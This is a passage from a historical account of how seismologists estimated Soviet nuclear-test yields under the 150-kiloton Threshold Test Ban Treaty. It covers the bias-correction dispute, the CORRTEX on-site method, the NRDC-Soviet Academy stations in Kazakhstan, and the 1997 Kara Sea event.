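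The bias correction is necessary because the upper mantle beneath Nevada, where the crust is stretching, is abnormally hot and may be partly molten. Hot rock absorbs much of the energy of a short-period P wave on its way down. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that absorbs little. Distant stations therefore record a larger P wave from a Soviet explosion than from an equal one in Nevada, so applying the Nevada formula without a correction overestimates the Soviet yield.

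The government had evidence of this as early as 1965. Long Shot, the Vela Uniform explosion in the Aleutians, had an announced yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300, which is 3.75 times too high. To express that error in magnitude units, one multiplies its logarithm by B. The official B is secret, so this calculation is only an illustration, with a slope of 0.787 that Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, published for Soviet sites:

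0.787 × log 3.75 = 0.787 × 0.574 ≈ 0.45

The Aleutian explosion thus looked almost half a magnitude unit larger than one of equal yield in Nevada would have. Long Shot was a single test under an Alaskan island, so it could not establish the correction for Kazakhstan, but it showed that a correction of this size was possible.

Small changes in the correction have large effects on the yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave a formula for large Nevada explosions, log q = 1.25 mb − 4.95. Evernden had once worked for AFTAC, and Gerald Marsh was a defense analyst at Argonne National Laboratory. After the late 1970s, the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had magnitudes of about 6.2. Their formula gives these yields for that magnitude:

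| Bias correction (magnitude units) | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

Each extra 0.1 of correction lowers the yield estimate by a quarter. The corrections mean little without the formulas they belong to. Sykes used a correction of only 0.35, but his formula for the Soviet site gives about 150 kilotons at magnitude 6.2. His 0.35 compares explosions in the same kind of rock, but most American tests took place in softer rock, and he put the overall difference between the sites at 0.4 to 0.5.

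### What a factor of two means

In the 1980s officials told Congress that seismic estimates of Soviet yields had a "factor-of-2 uncertainty", meaning that the true yield should lie between half and twice the estimate 95 percent of the time. If a country set off many explosions of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 percent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190.

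Robert Barker, who led the US side in talks on nuclear testing, told two Senate committees in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability", a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because it made twice the legal limit sound like a likely yield. Only 5 percent of measurements are off by more than a factor of 2, and half of those are too low, so a 300-kiloton test would have about 1 chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less.

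A country that wanted to cheat would probably need several tests. If the errors are random and independent, the chances multiply:

- One test of 300 kilotons reads 150 or less: 1 in 40.
- Two tests both do: 1 in 1,600.
- Three tests all do: 1 in 64,000.

This calculation makes cheating look harder than it was. A cheater would only need a reading low enough to leave room for doubt, not one of 150 kilotons, and a 300-kiloton test has an even chance of reading below 300. But even with 300 kilotons as the threshold, the chance that ten such tests in a row would all read below it is only about 1 in 1,000.

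The more serious difficulty is that the errors were not all independent. If the government subtracted a bias correction that was 0.24 magnitude units too large, it would halve every estimate of a Soviet yield, given the slope in Evernden and Marsh's formula. A 300-kiloton test would then be measured at 150 kilotons on average, and three such tests would all be measured at 150 or less one time in eight instead of one in 64,000. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that most of the uncertainty near 150 kilotons came from errors that all the measurements shared, because no one had calibrated the Soviet site. Its own odds of 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 64,000 therefore apply to a calibrated site. The Office replied that Soviet planners could exploit the error only if they knew that the American correction was wrong in their favor.

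If the correction is too small, a country that obeys the limit appears to break it repeatedly, and each new test seems to confirm the charge.

### Three waves instead of one

Seismologists could reduce the random part of the error by measuring other waves from the same explosion. Surface waves were one choice. Another was the Lg wave, which the Earth's crust traps and carries for thousands of kilometres across a continent. If Z methods each have an uncertainty factor K and their errors are independent, averaging them gives a factor of

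F = K^(1/√Z)

With K = 2, two methods give about 1.6 and three give about 1.5.

DARPA researchers combined three seismic measures of yield for Nevada tests. P waves alone had an uncertainty factor of 1.45, Lg waves 1.74, and a measure based on surface waves 2.13. A weighted average of the three had a factor of 1.33, as expected if their errors were fully independent. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that most seismologists expected a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 if the government used the same approach in Kazakhstan. Reaching 1.3 there would require calibration, because averaging doesn't remove the error from a wrong bias correction.

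The government's routine estimates did not yet combine the waves in this way, so policymakers kept hearing that the uncertainty was a factor of two. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered even that level of uncertainty acceptable. They reasoned that a single undetected test above the limit would bring little military advantage, and that a series of violations would be detected.

### The charge of violation

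When the limit took effect in 1976, AFTAC began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately to the Soviet government, which rejected the claim. In 1977 AFTAC's scientific review panel unanimously accepted that the yield estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested.

Accounts of the reason differ. Van der Vink and Paine write that the panel was deliberately cautious because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh write that the government never gave its reasons, and that it settled on 0.2 by "bureaucratic fiat" although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40. Evernden was not neutral, because some of that evidence was his own. The Defense Department's own studies had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, and the department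 had cleared them for publication.

Subtracting too small a correction makes the government less likely to miss a violation but more likely to mistake a legal test for one. If the true bias was 0.4 magnitude units and the government subtracted 0.2, an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons would appear to be about 270 kilotons. According to *nuclear test detection*, an article from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, people who believed the Soviet Union was cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons. The low end is about what the half-size correction would give for tests at the legal limit.

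The accusers' second argument did not depend on the correction. For about two years after the limit took effect, the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had magnitudes of no more than 5.8. The maximum then rose to 6.2. At a slope of 0.8, an increase of 0.4 means roughly three times the yield. If the Soviet Union had been testing right up to 150 kilotons in the first two years, the largest later tests must have been close to 500 kilotons.

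But the early tests need not have been at the limit. Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty took effect. Some seismologists suggested that the Soviet Union had moved its high-yield tests south from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where it had held its largest tests. Sykes later calculated that no test at Shagan River, the part of the Kazakh site used for the largest explosions, exceeded 120 kilotons between July 1973 and June 1979. His result is as consistent with a slow return to large tests there as with cheating, and it does not require a threefold breach of the treaty.

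The Reagan administration made the charge public, and its reports to Congress repeatedly called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told a House committee that the evidence as a whole had strengthened this finding. When members asked for the reasoning, he said that the United States could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely." Burns was treating uncertainty about the measurements as evidence of a violation, when it was a reason to withhold judgment.

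Officials disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had concluded some years earlier that there was no evidence of Soviet cheating on the treaty, and its director, Roger Batzel, repeated this to Congress in 1985. Several government panels of seismologists recommended a larger bias correction, and the government raised its correction more than once. The outside critics were therefore supporting one side of an argument already under way in private. They contributed by publishing calculations that members of Congress and other scientists could examine.

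### Checking the yields from outside

The most direct way around the bias was to use surface waves with a period of 20 seconds. These waves mostly avoid the hot mantle rock under Nevada, so one formula can give the yield of explosions in hard rock almost anywhere. In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984), Sykes and his Columbia colleague Ines Cifuentes used them to calibrate the P-wave formula for Kazakhstan. They confirmed that the bias was large and found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 through 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons.

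One sound technical objection to this method was that rock in many places is under natural stress, and an explosion that shatters it can release some of that stress, as a small earthquake would. The extra motion distorts the surface waves. At Shagan River it tended to make them too small, which would make the estimated yields too low and the bias too large. Sykes and Cifuentes therefore calibrated only on explosions that had released little or no stress. They could recognize these because stress release produces Love waves, a second kind of surface wave that moves the ground from side to side. An explosion alone produces hardly any.

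Evernden and Marsh compared the P waves and surface waves from 33 Soviet explosions. Without a bias correction, the Nevada P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. They then looked for evidence that did not depend on the surface waves or on the height of the P wave from the test itself.

One source was the Soviet Union's own seismological bulletins, which disclosed no yields but had for decades printed the times when P waves from earthquakes reached a station at Semipalatinsk. Hot rock both delays and weakens P waves, so arrival times give a separate estimate of how much the rock beneath a site weakens them. The estimate for Semipalatinsk was 0.45, with a stated error of 0.02, and it was useful evidence for the Soviet Union's defense.

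Another argument for the larger correction came from Soviet warheads. The CIA estimated that those on missiles deployed in the mid-1970s had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the estimated yields of five large pre-treaty tests on Novaya Zemlya were 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. With 0.35, they were 400 to 500. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976*, a separate analysis of surface and P waves, similarly found a cluster of six tests near 500 kilotons. The warhead comparison is weaker evidence than the seismology because it assumes that Soviet designers tested those warheads at full yield.

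Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest tests in Kazakhstan averaged about 175 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. They suspected slight errors in the formula or in their knowledge of the local rock, and argued that the Soviet Union would have gained nothing technically by testing at 175. They admitted that this was an expectation, and they had not demonstrated it. Sykes's group reached lower figures, with P-wave and surface-wave estimates for the six largest tests from 1976 to 1986 that averaged 149.7 kilotons and went no higher than 161.

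How much of this work depended on the standard network, the WWSSN, varies from study to study:

- **Sykes and his colleagues at Columbia** took most of their P-wave data from the bulletins of the International Seismological Centre in England and the USGS. These combine readings from all kinds of stations. For the surface waves, the 1991 study used digital stations in Eurasia, nearly all of the data dating from after late 1978. The Air Force paid for that study.
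- **Evernden and Marsh** used USGS magnitudes, Sykes and Cifuentes's results, and the Soviet bulletins. They worked for the USGS and a national laboratory but wrote in their own names.
- **Large arrays** supplied the Lg waves. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, estimated yields at Shagan River with data from arrays in Norway and Germany, about 4,000 kilometres away. Their results agreed with Sykes's to within about 15 percent.
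- **The standard stations** supplied the seismograms for Chan, McLaughlin and colleagues (1988), in *Yield Estimation of Novaya Zemlya Explosions from Short-Period Body Waves*. They worked for Teledyne Geotech, a company in Alexandria, Virginia.

The standard stations also recorded a Soviet test of only 1.1 kilotons in 1966, at Azgir near the Caspian Sea. Sykes measured its magnitude from the seismograms of 16 stations and could easily see the P wave at many of the better WWSSN stations. The test was useful because the Soviet Union, which described it as a peaceful explosion, had long ago announced its yield.

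For the disputed tests of 1976 and later, though, the WWSSN was one of several sources of data. Its stations' readings went into the worldwide averages, but no study of the TTBT limit depended on its film as Sykes's 1967 work on ocean ridges had. Worldwide averages worked well here because the explosions were so large. With 80 to 100 stations and a correction for each station's tendency to read high or low, Sykes reduced the random error in a large test's magnitude to 0.03 or less, which changes the yield by under 10 percent. The outsiders needed an argument about rock and open data from many sources, but not from any particular network.

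They did not need private money either. In 1991 the Air Force was paying Sykes for work that contradicted what the government had been telling Congress. The report carried a disclaimer that his conclusions did not represent official policy, and the Air Force approved it for unlimited release.

### The case for measuring on the spot

The administration's technical case was stronger than its charge of cheating. No American had measured the yield of an explosion at a Soviet site, so every bias correction was an inference. The data exchange promised in the treaty would have relied on yields that the Soviet Union supplied and no one could independently check. By understating the yields of the calibration tests, the Soviet Union could have made all its later tests look smaller. Barker argued that violations at 300 to 450 kilotons would matter militarily because most Soviet missile warheads were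 by then in the 500-kiloton range. A government that believed this had some reason to prefer false alarms to missed violations.

*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, sets out the conclusion that followed: distant seismic stations were not accurate enough for effective verification, and the United States should turn to hydrodynamics, which means measuring the shock wave in the rock close to the explosion. The American technique was CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. It works as follows:

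1. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable to below the depth of the bomb.
2. The explosion sends out a shock wave that crushes the cable and short-circuits it, from the point nearest the bomb upward.
3. Equipment at the surface measures, many times in a few thousandths of a second, how much of the cable is left. This shows how fast the shock wave is spreading.
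4. Analysts fit a formula to the measurements, since a larger explosion produces a faster shock.

One version of the formula is

R = 6.29 × W^0.175 × t^0.475

where R is the radius of the shock wave in metres, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time in milliseconds. The radius depends only weakly on the yield, so a small mistake in distance becomes a large one in the result. For a 150-kiloton explosion, the useful measurements fall between about 11 and 24 metres. An error of one metre at 17 metres is 6 percent of the distance, and dividing by 0.175 gives 34 percent of the yield, or about 50 kilotons. Engineers therefore have to survey the hole very precisely.

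The State Department expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for explosions above 50 kilotons in rock that American testers knew. Van der Vink and Paine complain that officials often left out the rock condition, and that they called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement although, like seismic methods, it infers yield from ground movement. Both complaints are fair. Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, shows how much the estimate depends on experience from earlier tests. Averaging all the data from the first 4.5 milliseconds gives 110 kilotons, but a narrower window chosen from those earlier tests gives 60. In a small test in alluvium, which is loose sediment, the standard formula gave only about 60 percent of the true yield.

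Unlike readings from distant stations, CORRTEX measurements did not depend on the mantle, so they could provide an independent check on the bias correction. The Office of Technology Assessment wanted the two countries to measure one or a few Soviet explosions with CORRTEX, use the results to calibrate the seismic formula, and then rely on seismology at the same factor of 1.3. The administration instead wanted to use CORRTEX for every test above 50 kilotons.

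Critics suspected that this preference had less to do with accuracy than with avoiding a complete ban. CORRTEX needs advance notice and access to the site, so it cannot detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that officials who hoped to slow the move toward a test ban saw the technique's limitations as virtues. His remark is good evidence that some officials thought this way, but it is not evidence about how well the technique measures yield. A person could also sincerely want better measurements of the Soviet tests while opposing a ban.

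### The 1988 report and the joint experiment

The Office of Technology Assessment published its study in May 1988. Its advisers included Sykes and Paul Richards, both critics of the official position, but people from AFTAC, DARPA and the weapons laboratories also took part in its workshop on yields. The office found that the Soviet tests fitted a pattern of compliance with the 150-kiloton limit. With a bias correction below 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit. When the office applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. If a country tests close to a limit, random error alone will push some of the estimates above it.

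At a House hearing that June, administration witnesses called the study flawed. The committee asked for the technical evidence, but the administration supplied none. In a foreword to the printed hearing, the committee's chairman criticized the witnesses for making charges they could not support.

By this time the two governments had agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each would set off one explosion of between 100 and 150 kilotons and let the other measure it with hydrodynamic and seismic instruments. The governments kept the results secret, but newspapers obtained some of them.

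| | American test, Nevada | Soviet test, Shagan River, 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| On-site measurements | 155 and 163 kilotons (CORRTEX) | 115 (American) and 122 (Soviet) kilotons |
| Distant seismic estimate | 140 kilotons (Soviet) | 113 kilotons (Sykes and Ekstrom) |

In Nevada, CORRTEX, the method that the administration favored, apparently showed the United States exceeding the limit. The State Department said the test complied, and the Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that data from the distant seismic stations the Americans distrusted also indicated compliance. This is only weak evidence against CORRTEX, because if the true yield was 140 kilotons, both readings were within the claimed 30 percent margin of error. But the readings show that CORRTEX could also make a legal test look like a violation.

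The Soviet test was more useful for the old dispute. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated its yield from surface and P waves, using formulas they had derived before the experiment. They got 113 kilotons, very close to the reported on-site figures. A formula with the half-size correction would have given about 200 kilotons. But one explosion is a limited test, and Sykes and Ekstrom put the chance that the true yield lay between 88 and 145 kilotons, a factor of 1.28 either way, at about 68 percent.

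More evidence came from the Soviet Union in 1989, when a Soviet journal published yields for many past tests in Kazakhstan. These were unverified figures from the accused party, so Sykes used them only as a check. He first built his formula from explosions elsewhere, corrected for the local rock, and left the new Soviet yields out. He then compared:

| Date of test | Yield published in 1989 | Sykes's estimate |
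|---|---|---|
| 10 February 1972 | 16 kilotons | 18 kilotons |
| 2 November 1972 | 165 kilotons | 154 kilotons |
| 10 December 1972 | 140 kilotons | 138 kilotons |

The Soviet figures were probably about right. To invent them, officials would have had to match a formula that Sykes had not yet published, at both small and large yields. The United States held more data, including yields the Soviet Union had provided for five earlier tests, but refused to release it. The NRDC sued for this information, and the case ended without success after the Soviet Union dissolved.

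In its February 1990 report to Congress, the Bush administration stopped describing Soviet violations as "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" that a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. It did not withdraw the charge or say that the earlier estimates had been wrong. That September the Senate approved the treaty, along with new verification arrangements that included on-site measurement.

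Sykes published his fullest list of yields the next year. Five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had estimates above 150 kilotons, from 157 to 170, but all were consistent with a true yield of 150. The method could have exposed a larger violation. Sykes could say with high confidence that a test in July 1973, before the limit applied, had exceeded 150 kilotons, because its estimated yield was 193. But the method could not detect an excess of 10 percent or less. If there were any small breaches, he thought the most likely were the tests of 18 August 1979 and 27 October 1984, estimated at 169 and 170 kilotons. The treaty's allowance might have covered such breaches if they were unintended.

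## American seismic stations beside the Soviet test site, 1986–1990

The American seismologists who disputed the charges against the Soviet Union worked mostly with data from stations outside Soviet territory. In July 1986 some of them began recording in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that had made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

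The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had suspended nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban. The Soviet pause ended in February 1987. By then the United States had carried out 26 more tests, four of them unannounced, according to a Soviet spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times (*A-Test Not Part of Series*, 1987).

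### Six days from proposal to signature

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, had the idea while trying to count secret American tests. As he recalls in *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026), he realized that seismographs outside the Nevada Test Site could pick up small explosions there. But he thought nobody would pay for a project that watched only the United States, and a colleague suggested putting stations in both countries.

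In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev. A Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also ask Reagan to stop testing, which ended that plan. Other American scientists then put Cochran in touch with Yevgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy, who organized a workshop in Moscow. Cochran presented his proposal on 22 May, and Velikhov and NRDC's chairman signed an agreement on 28 May.

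*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) gives three aims for the project. Two were openly political: to show that verification inside each country need not prevent a test ban, and to show that American and Soviet scientists could work together toward one. The third was to collect data for designing a monitoring network.

NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. Its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimates the first year's cost at $2.4 million. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) lists the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Ploughshares Fund among the main donors.

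Cochran knew no seismology, so he asked Charles Archambeau, who had lost his place on AFTAC's review panel, to assemble a team. Archambeau recruited Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and James Brune, the seismologist who had objected to government contracts. Lynn Sykes sat on the science committee, and Paul Richards was an alternate member. Archambeau and Sykes were now bypassing the Pentagon, whose Vela Uniform program had supported their early work.

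The US government took no part in the project but at first did not try to stop it. The deputy secretary of state wrote a letter neither endorsing nor opposing the trip to Moscow, and the Commerce Department approved the export of the instruments in little more than a week.

The Americans reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment but without full Soviet permission, and officials told them they could not go to Kazakhstan. Cochran and a Soviet academician then negotiated a memorandum stating that the research could succeed without recording nuclear tests. The team set up its first station at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, the day the Communist Party leadership formally approved the project. By the end of August, the team had added stations at Bayanaul and Karasu.

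### What nearby stations could measure

The team started with portable seismometers and digital recorders, mostly on loan from Scripps. Soviet crews drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite hills, and in early 1987 the two teams began installing new equipment that cost more than $600,000. Each hole held a seismometer that could record vibrations of up to 100 cycles per second, while other instruments near the surface recorded slower motion. The standard network's short-period seismographs responded best at about one cycle per second.

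Distant stations record very little of a seismic signal's high-frequency energy. Rock absorbs roughly the same share of a wave's energy in each cycle, and a wave of 30 cycles per second goes through thirty times as many cycles on its way to a station as a wave of one cycle per second.

High-frequency signals mattered because exploding a bomb in a large cavity muffles high frequencies less than low ones. In 1986 Evernden, Archambeau and a colleague argued that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on explosions above one kiloton even if the tester used a cavity. They assumed that the Soviet Union had enough quiet sites and that waves of 30 to 40 cycles per second traveled well through its old, stable rock. The Kazakh stations let American seismologists test both assumptions.

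The sites were fairly quiet, especially underground. According to *Studies of High-Frequency Seismic Noise in Eastern Kazakhstan* (1988), in light wind at two of the stations, noise above about 20 cycles per second was some 10 decibels lower in the boreholes than at the surface. That is about a third of the amplitude. At Karasu, on exposed ground, the difference was 15 to 20 decibels. The noise was still 10 to 20 decibels higher than at Lajitas, an exceptionally quiet site in Texas.

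The two teams set off three chemical explosions of 10, 20 and 10 tons in September 1987 to test how well seismic waves traveled. They chose these sizes to imitate a one-kiloton nuclear explosion in a cavity. In the Sterling test in Mississippi, a cavity had reduced the signal about seventyfold, which would make one kiloton look like roughly 14 tons.

Given, Tarasov and colleagues (1990) report in *High-frequency seismic observation in Eastern Kazakhstan, USSR* that P waves traveling through the crust reached up to 400 times the noise, and Lg waves up to 200 times. Lg waves were still twice as strong as the noise at 50 cycles per second about 250 kilometres from the source, but at 680 kilometres they fell to twice the noise at about 14 cycles per second.

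Archambeau concluded that seismologists could detect a one-kiloton explosion in a cavity from well over 1,000 kilometres away, across an area of more than 3 million square kilometres. The recordings support detection at several hundred kilometres, but the longer range is an extrapolation. The recordings also only partly support relying on waves of 30 to 40 cycles per second. With 25 stations evenly spaced across the Soviet Union's 22 million square kilometres, some places would be more than 600 kilometres from the nearest station, and near that distance the test explosions produced a clear signal only at lower frequencies.

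The results also depended on the local rock. In a similar experiment in Nevada, the signals above one cycle per second were much weaker, although the noise was about the same. Seismologists therefore could not assume that a network would perform equally well in every part of the Soviet Union.

Physics Today reported in *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) that waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand reached the stations about a minute before those from one of the chemical explosions. The explosion stood out because of its higher frequencies, but the earthquake waves had lost most of their high frequencies while crossing more than 10,000 kilometres of rock. A small earthquake nearby would have been harder to distinguish from an explosion, but the area around the test site has almost none.

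The stations could also measure how much the rock beneath Kazakhstan weakened P waves, the main cause of the magnitude bias, without recording a Soviet test:

1. The United States sets off an explosion in Nevada.
2. Seismologists compare its P-wave magnitude at the Kazakh stations with its magnitude at well-calibrated stations elsewhere.
3. A wave loses as much strength going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it would going the other way. If the Kazakh readings are unusually high, the rock there absorbs little, and P waves from a Soviet explosion should also leave the area at close to full strength.

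Physics Today called these the first unclassified data on P-wave losses between the two test areas. In their Russian history of the project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (2018), Amramina and Pilipenko report that Soviet explosions should produce waves more than twice as large as those from equal Nevada explosions at the same distance. Doubling the amplitude adds 0.3 magnitude units, so this agrees reasonably well with the 0.35 correction Sykes used.

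### Restrictions in both countries

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987 and required the stations to shut down for each test. A few days before a test, a military official flew to each station to have the instruments turned off and sealed, then returned the day after the test. The Americans had trouble getting to the stations to restart them, and Cochran said in April that the stations had been off about half the time since testing resumed.

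The scientists thus had excellent instruments close to Soviet nuclear explosions but no recordings of the explosions. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the project was meant to show how to detect secret tests under a ban. His argument was reasonable, but without recordings the stations could not measure the yields of new Soviet tests. The shutdown orders did give NRDC official advance notice of Soviet tests, which no outsider had had before.

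The Soviet government could not hide the explosions by switching off the Kazakh stations, since others around the world still recorded them. The standard network had let seismologists study Soviet tests without Soviet permission. With the Kazakh stations, they could choose their own instruments and collect data that no distant station could provide, but only on terms the Soviet government accepted.

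The US government also required Soviet seismologists to watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the on-site method the administration favored, before visiting the proposed sites around the Nevada Test Site. The Soviet government refused, so in November 1986 its seismologists had to choose three sites in a meeting room in La Jolla, California, using slides, rock samples and maps. American researchers began recording at those sites in February 1987 without the Soviet seismologists.

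Soviet scientists did not get permission to do fieldwork in Nevada until the spring of 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*. They later installed a Soviet digital recording system beside the American equipment at Deep Springs, California.

Archambeau may also have lost funding because he worked with Soviet scientists. Partridge (2001) writes in *When Science Trumps Politics* that Archambeau lost half the federal funding for his unrelated research. Partridge was Archambeau's friend and colleague and gives no documents to support the claim, but it fits Archambeau's own account of why other seismologists avoided such work.

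### From a private project to a government one

In June 1987 NRDC and the Academy agreed to move the three stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site and add two more. In return for the greater distance, the stations could record Soviet nuclear tests, and both sides would get all the data. The Academy would run the stations with occasional American help. Four of them, at Obninsk, Arti, Kislovodsk and Garm, were operating by September 1988, when the Soviet Union held its part of the Joint Verification Experiment.

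Some members of Congress wanted the US government to take over. According to van der Vink and Paine, they proposed in July 1987 that the USGS install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government seemed willing, but the White House rejected the proposal during negotiations over the 1988 defense bill. Meanwhile, the administration complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In June 1988 it told a House committee that stations there would serve "no practical purpose" for comparison with CORRTEX, and that there was too little evidence for the accuracy of seismic yield estimates.

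Their article is the main account of the rejection, and Paine was close to the events. He worked for Senator Edward Kennedy at the time and, as Cochran recalls, drafted the legislation that moved the project to government funding.

In April 1988 IRIS, the university consortium behind the Global Seismographic Network, and the USGS set up a joint program with the Soviet Academy. Scripps remained the main American contractor, so many of the same scientists could continue without relying on foundations. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, says that Congress funded the program by adding money to DARPA's monitoring budget. In 2026 he remembered the Air Force as the sponsor, but his 1990 statement is probably more reliable.

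By the early 1990s the program had grown to 11 operating stations across the former Soviet Union and was installing seven more, while a comparable number in the United States sent data to Russia. The 1990 verification protocol for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty named Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk as stations where the United States could measure the yields of Soviet tests seismically. NRDC and the Academy had set up two of the three.

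### Science, diplomacy and publicity

The project's scientific results were useful but modest. Soviet participants told Amramina and Pilipenko in interviews that specialists already knew most of what the experiments found, including the difference in wave loss between the two sites. The project mainly refined those findings and demonstrated them in public. This assessment is somewhat more credible because both historians were affiliated with the Moscow institute that ran the Soviet side and had little reason to play down its work.

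The project was more convincing as a political demonstration. Officials had long doubted that the Soviet government would accept American stations, and it had now accepted three. NRDC said the project helped persuade key moderates in the House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. Negotiators dropped the measure before it became law. Physics Today suggested that the project may have helped restart test-ban talks in 1987.

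The Soviet government had shown that it was willing to host an American station before NRDC's project. In 1979 the United States proposed one at Obninsk, and Moscow agreed within a few months. Washington then withdrew the offer because of export controls it imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. NRDC set up working stations, which were harder to dismiss than a diplomatic promise.

The Soviet government also wanted publicity. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) instructed the propaganda department to promote the project, publish an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and show American scientists on television. Cochran, who sought press coverage himself, says Velikhov used the project to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness.

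But the same resolution promised government support for the agreement, and the publicity would have achieved little without real stations. Publicity carried risks, too. In September 1987 three members of Congress visited the stations and then, partly through NRDC's mediation, a disputed Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. They concluded that the radar would violate the 1972 treaty on missile defenses if the Soviet Union switched it on.

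Despite this openness, according to Amramina and Pilipenko, Soviet censors in this period cut articles about the alleged treaty violations out of Western journals before the journals reached Soviet libraries, even when the articles argued that the Soviet Union had complied.

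## Independent checks of nuclear-test claims, 1997–2026

Disputes over testing changed after governments began signing the CTBT in September 1996. Under the earlier 150-kiloton limit, everyone agreed that the Soviet Union was setting off large explosions and argued about their size. Under a complete ban, the argument is usually about whether a small event was a nuclear explosion at all. India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced tests since 1996, but Russia and China have not, so an accusation against either of them is about secret testing. A country testing in secret would try to keep the seismic signal small.

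In 1997 seismologists outside government used open data to refute an accusation against Russia. In 2026 they could neither confirm nor refute one against China, because the event was much smaller and they had good data from only one station.

### The Kara Sea event of 16 August 1997

Early on a Saturday morning, a seismic event of about magnitude 3.5 occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. The Pentagon had already set up a prototype of the test-ban treaty's data center in Arlington, Virginia. About an hour after the event, the center's computers combined signals from five stations in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia and placed the source under the Kara Sea, southeast of the islands.

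Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at the Lamont observatory, explained in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* why the location alone almost ruled out a nuclear test. Seismologists draw an ellipse around each calculated location to show where the source probably lies, in this case with 90 percent confidence. The ellipse shifts with the wave speeds assumed for the rock, but every ellipse for this event lay entirely at sea, in water about 400 metres deep. A nuclear test there would have needed a huge drilling operation, and underwater microphones or radiation detectors might have picked it up.

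Ringdal (1997), of the Norwegian monitoring foundation NORSAR, also put the event at least 100 kilometres from the test site. Later estimates run up to 130 kilometres. His error ellipse extended only about 10 kilometres from its center at its longest, though he was unsure how well it represented the real error. He also thought the data could not show how deep the event was, and a depth of several kilometres would have ruled out a bomb.

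The nearest treaty station, the ARCESS array in northern Norway, was out of operation that day. It would have recorded the high-frequency waves that best separate small explosions from small earthquakes. Seismologists instead used KEV, an open Global Seismographic Network station nearby in northern Finland. KEV had also recorded Soviet nuclear explosions on Novaya Zemlya, so they could compare its records of the new event with those of known tests.

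The simplest comparison used the delay between P waves and S waves, which are slower and shake the ground from side to side. The delay grows with distance. At KEV it was about eight seconds longer for the August event than for the Soviet test of 24 October 1990. Just below the crust, P waves travel at about 8 kilometres per second and S waves at about 4.6, so each extra kilometre adds

1/4.6 − 1/8 ≈ 0.092 seconds

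Eight seconds therefore corresponds to roughly 87 kilometres. This agrees fairly well with Richards and Kim's locations, which put the August event 1,127 kilometres from KEV and the 1990 test 1,048 kilometres away, a difference of 79 kilometres. One station's delay gives a distance but no direction, so on this evidence the source could have been anywhere on a circle around KEV, but the test site was well inside that circle. An error in the station's clock could not have caused the discrepancy, because the same clock timed both waves.

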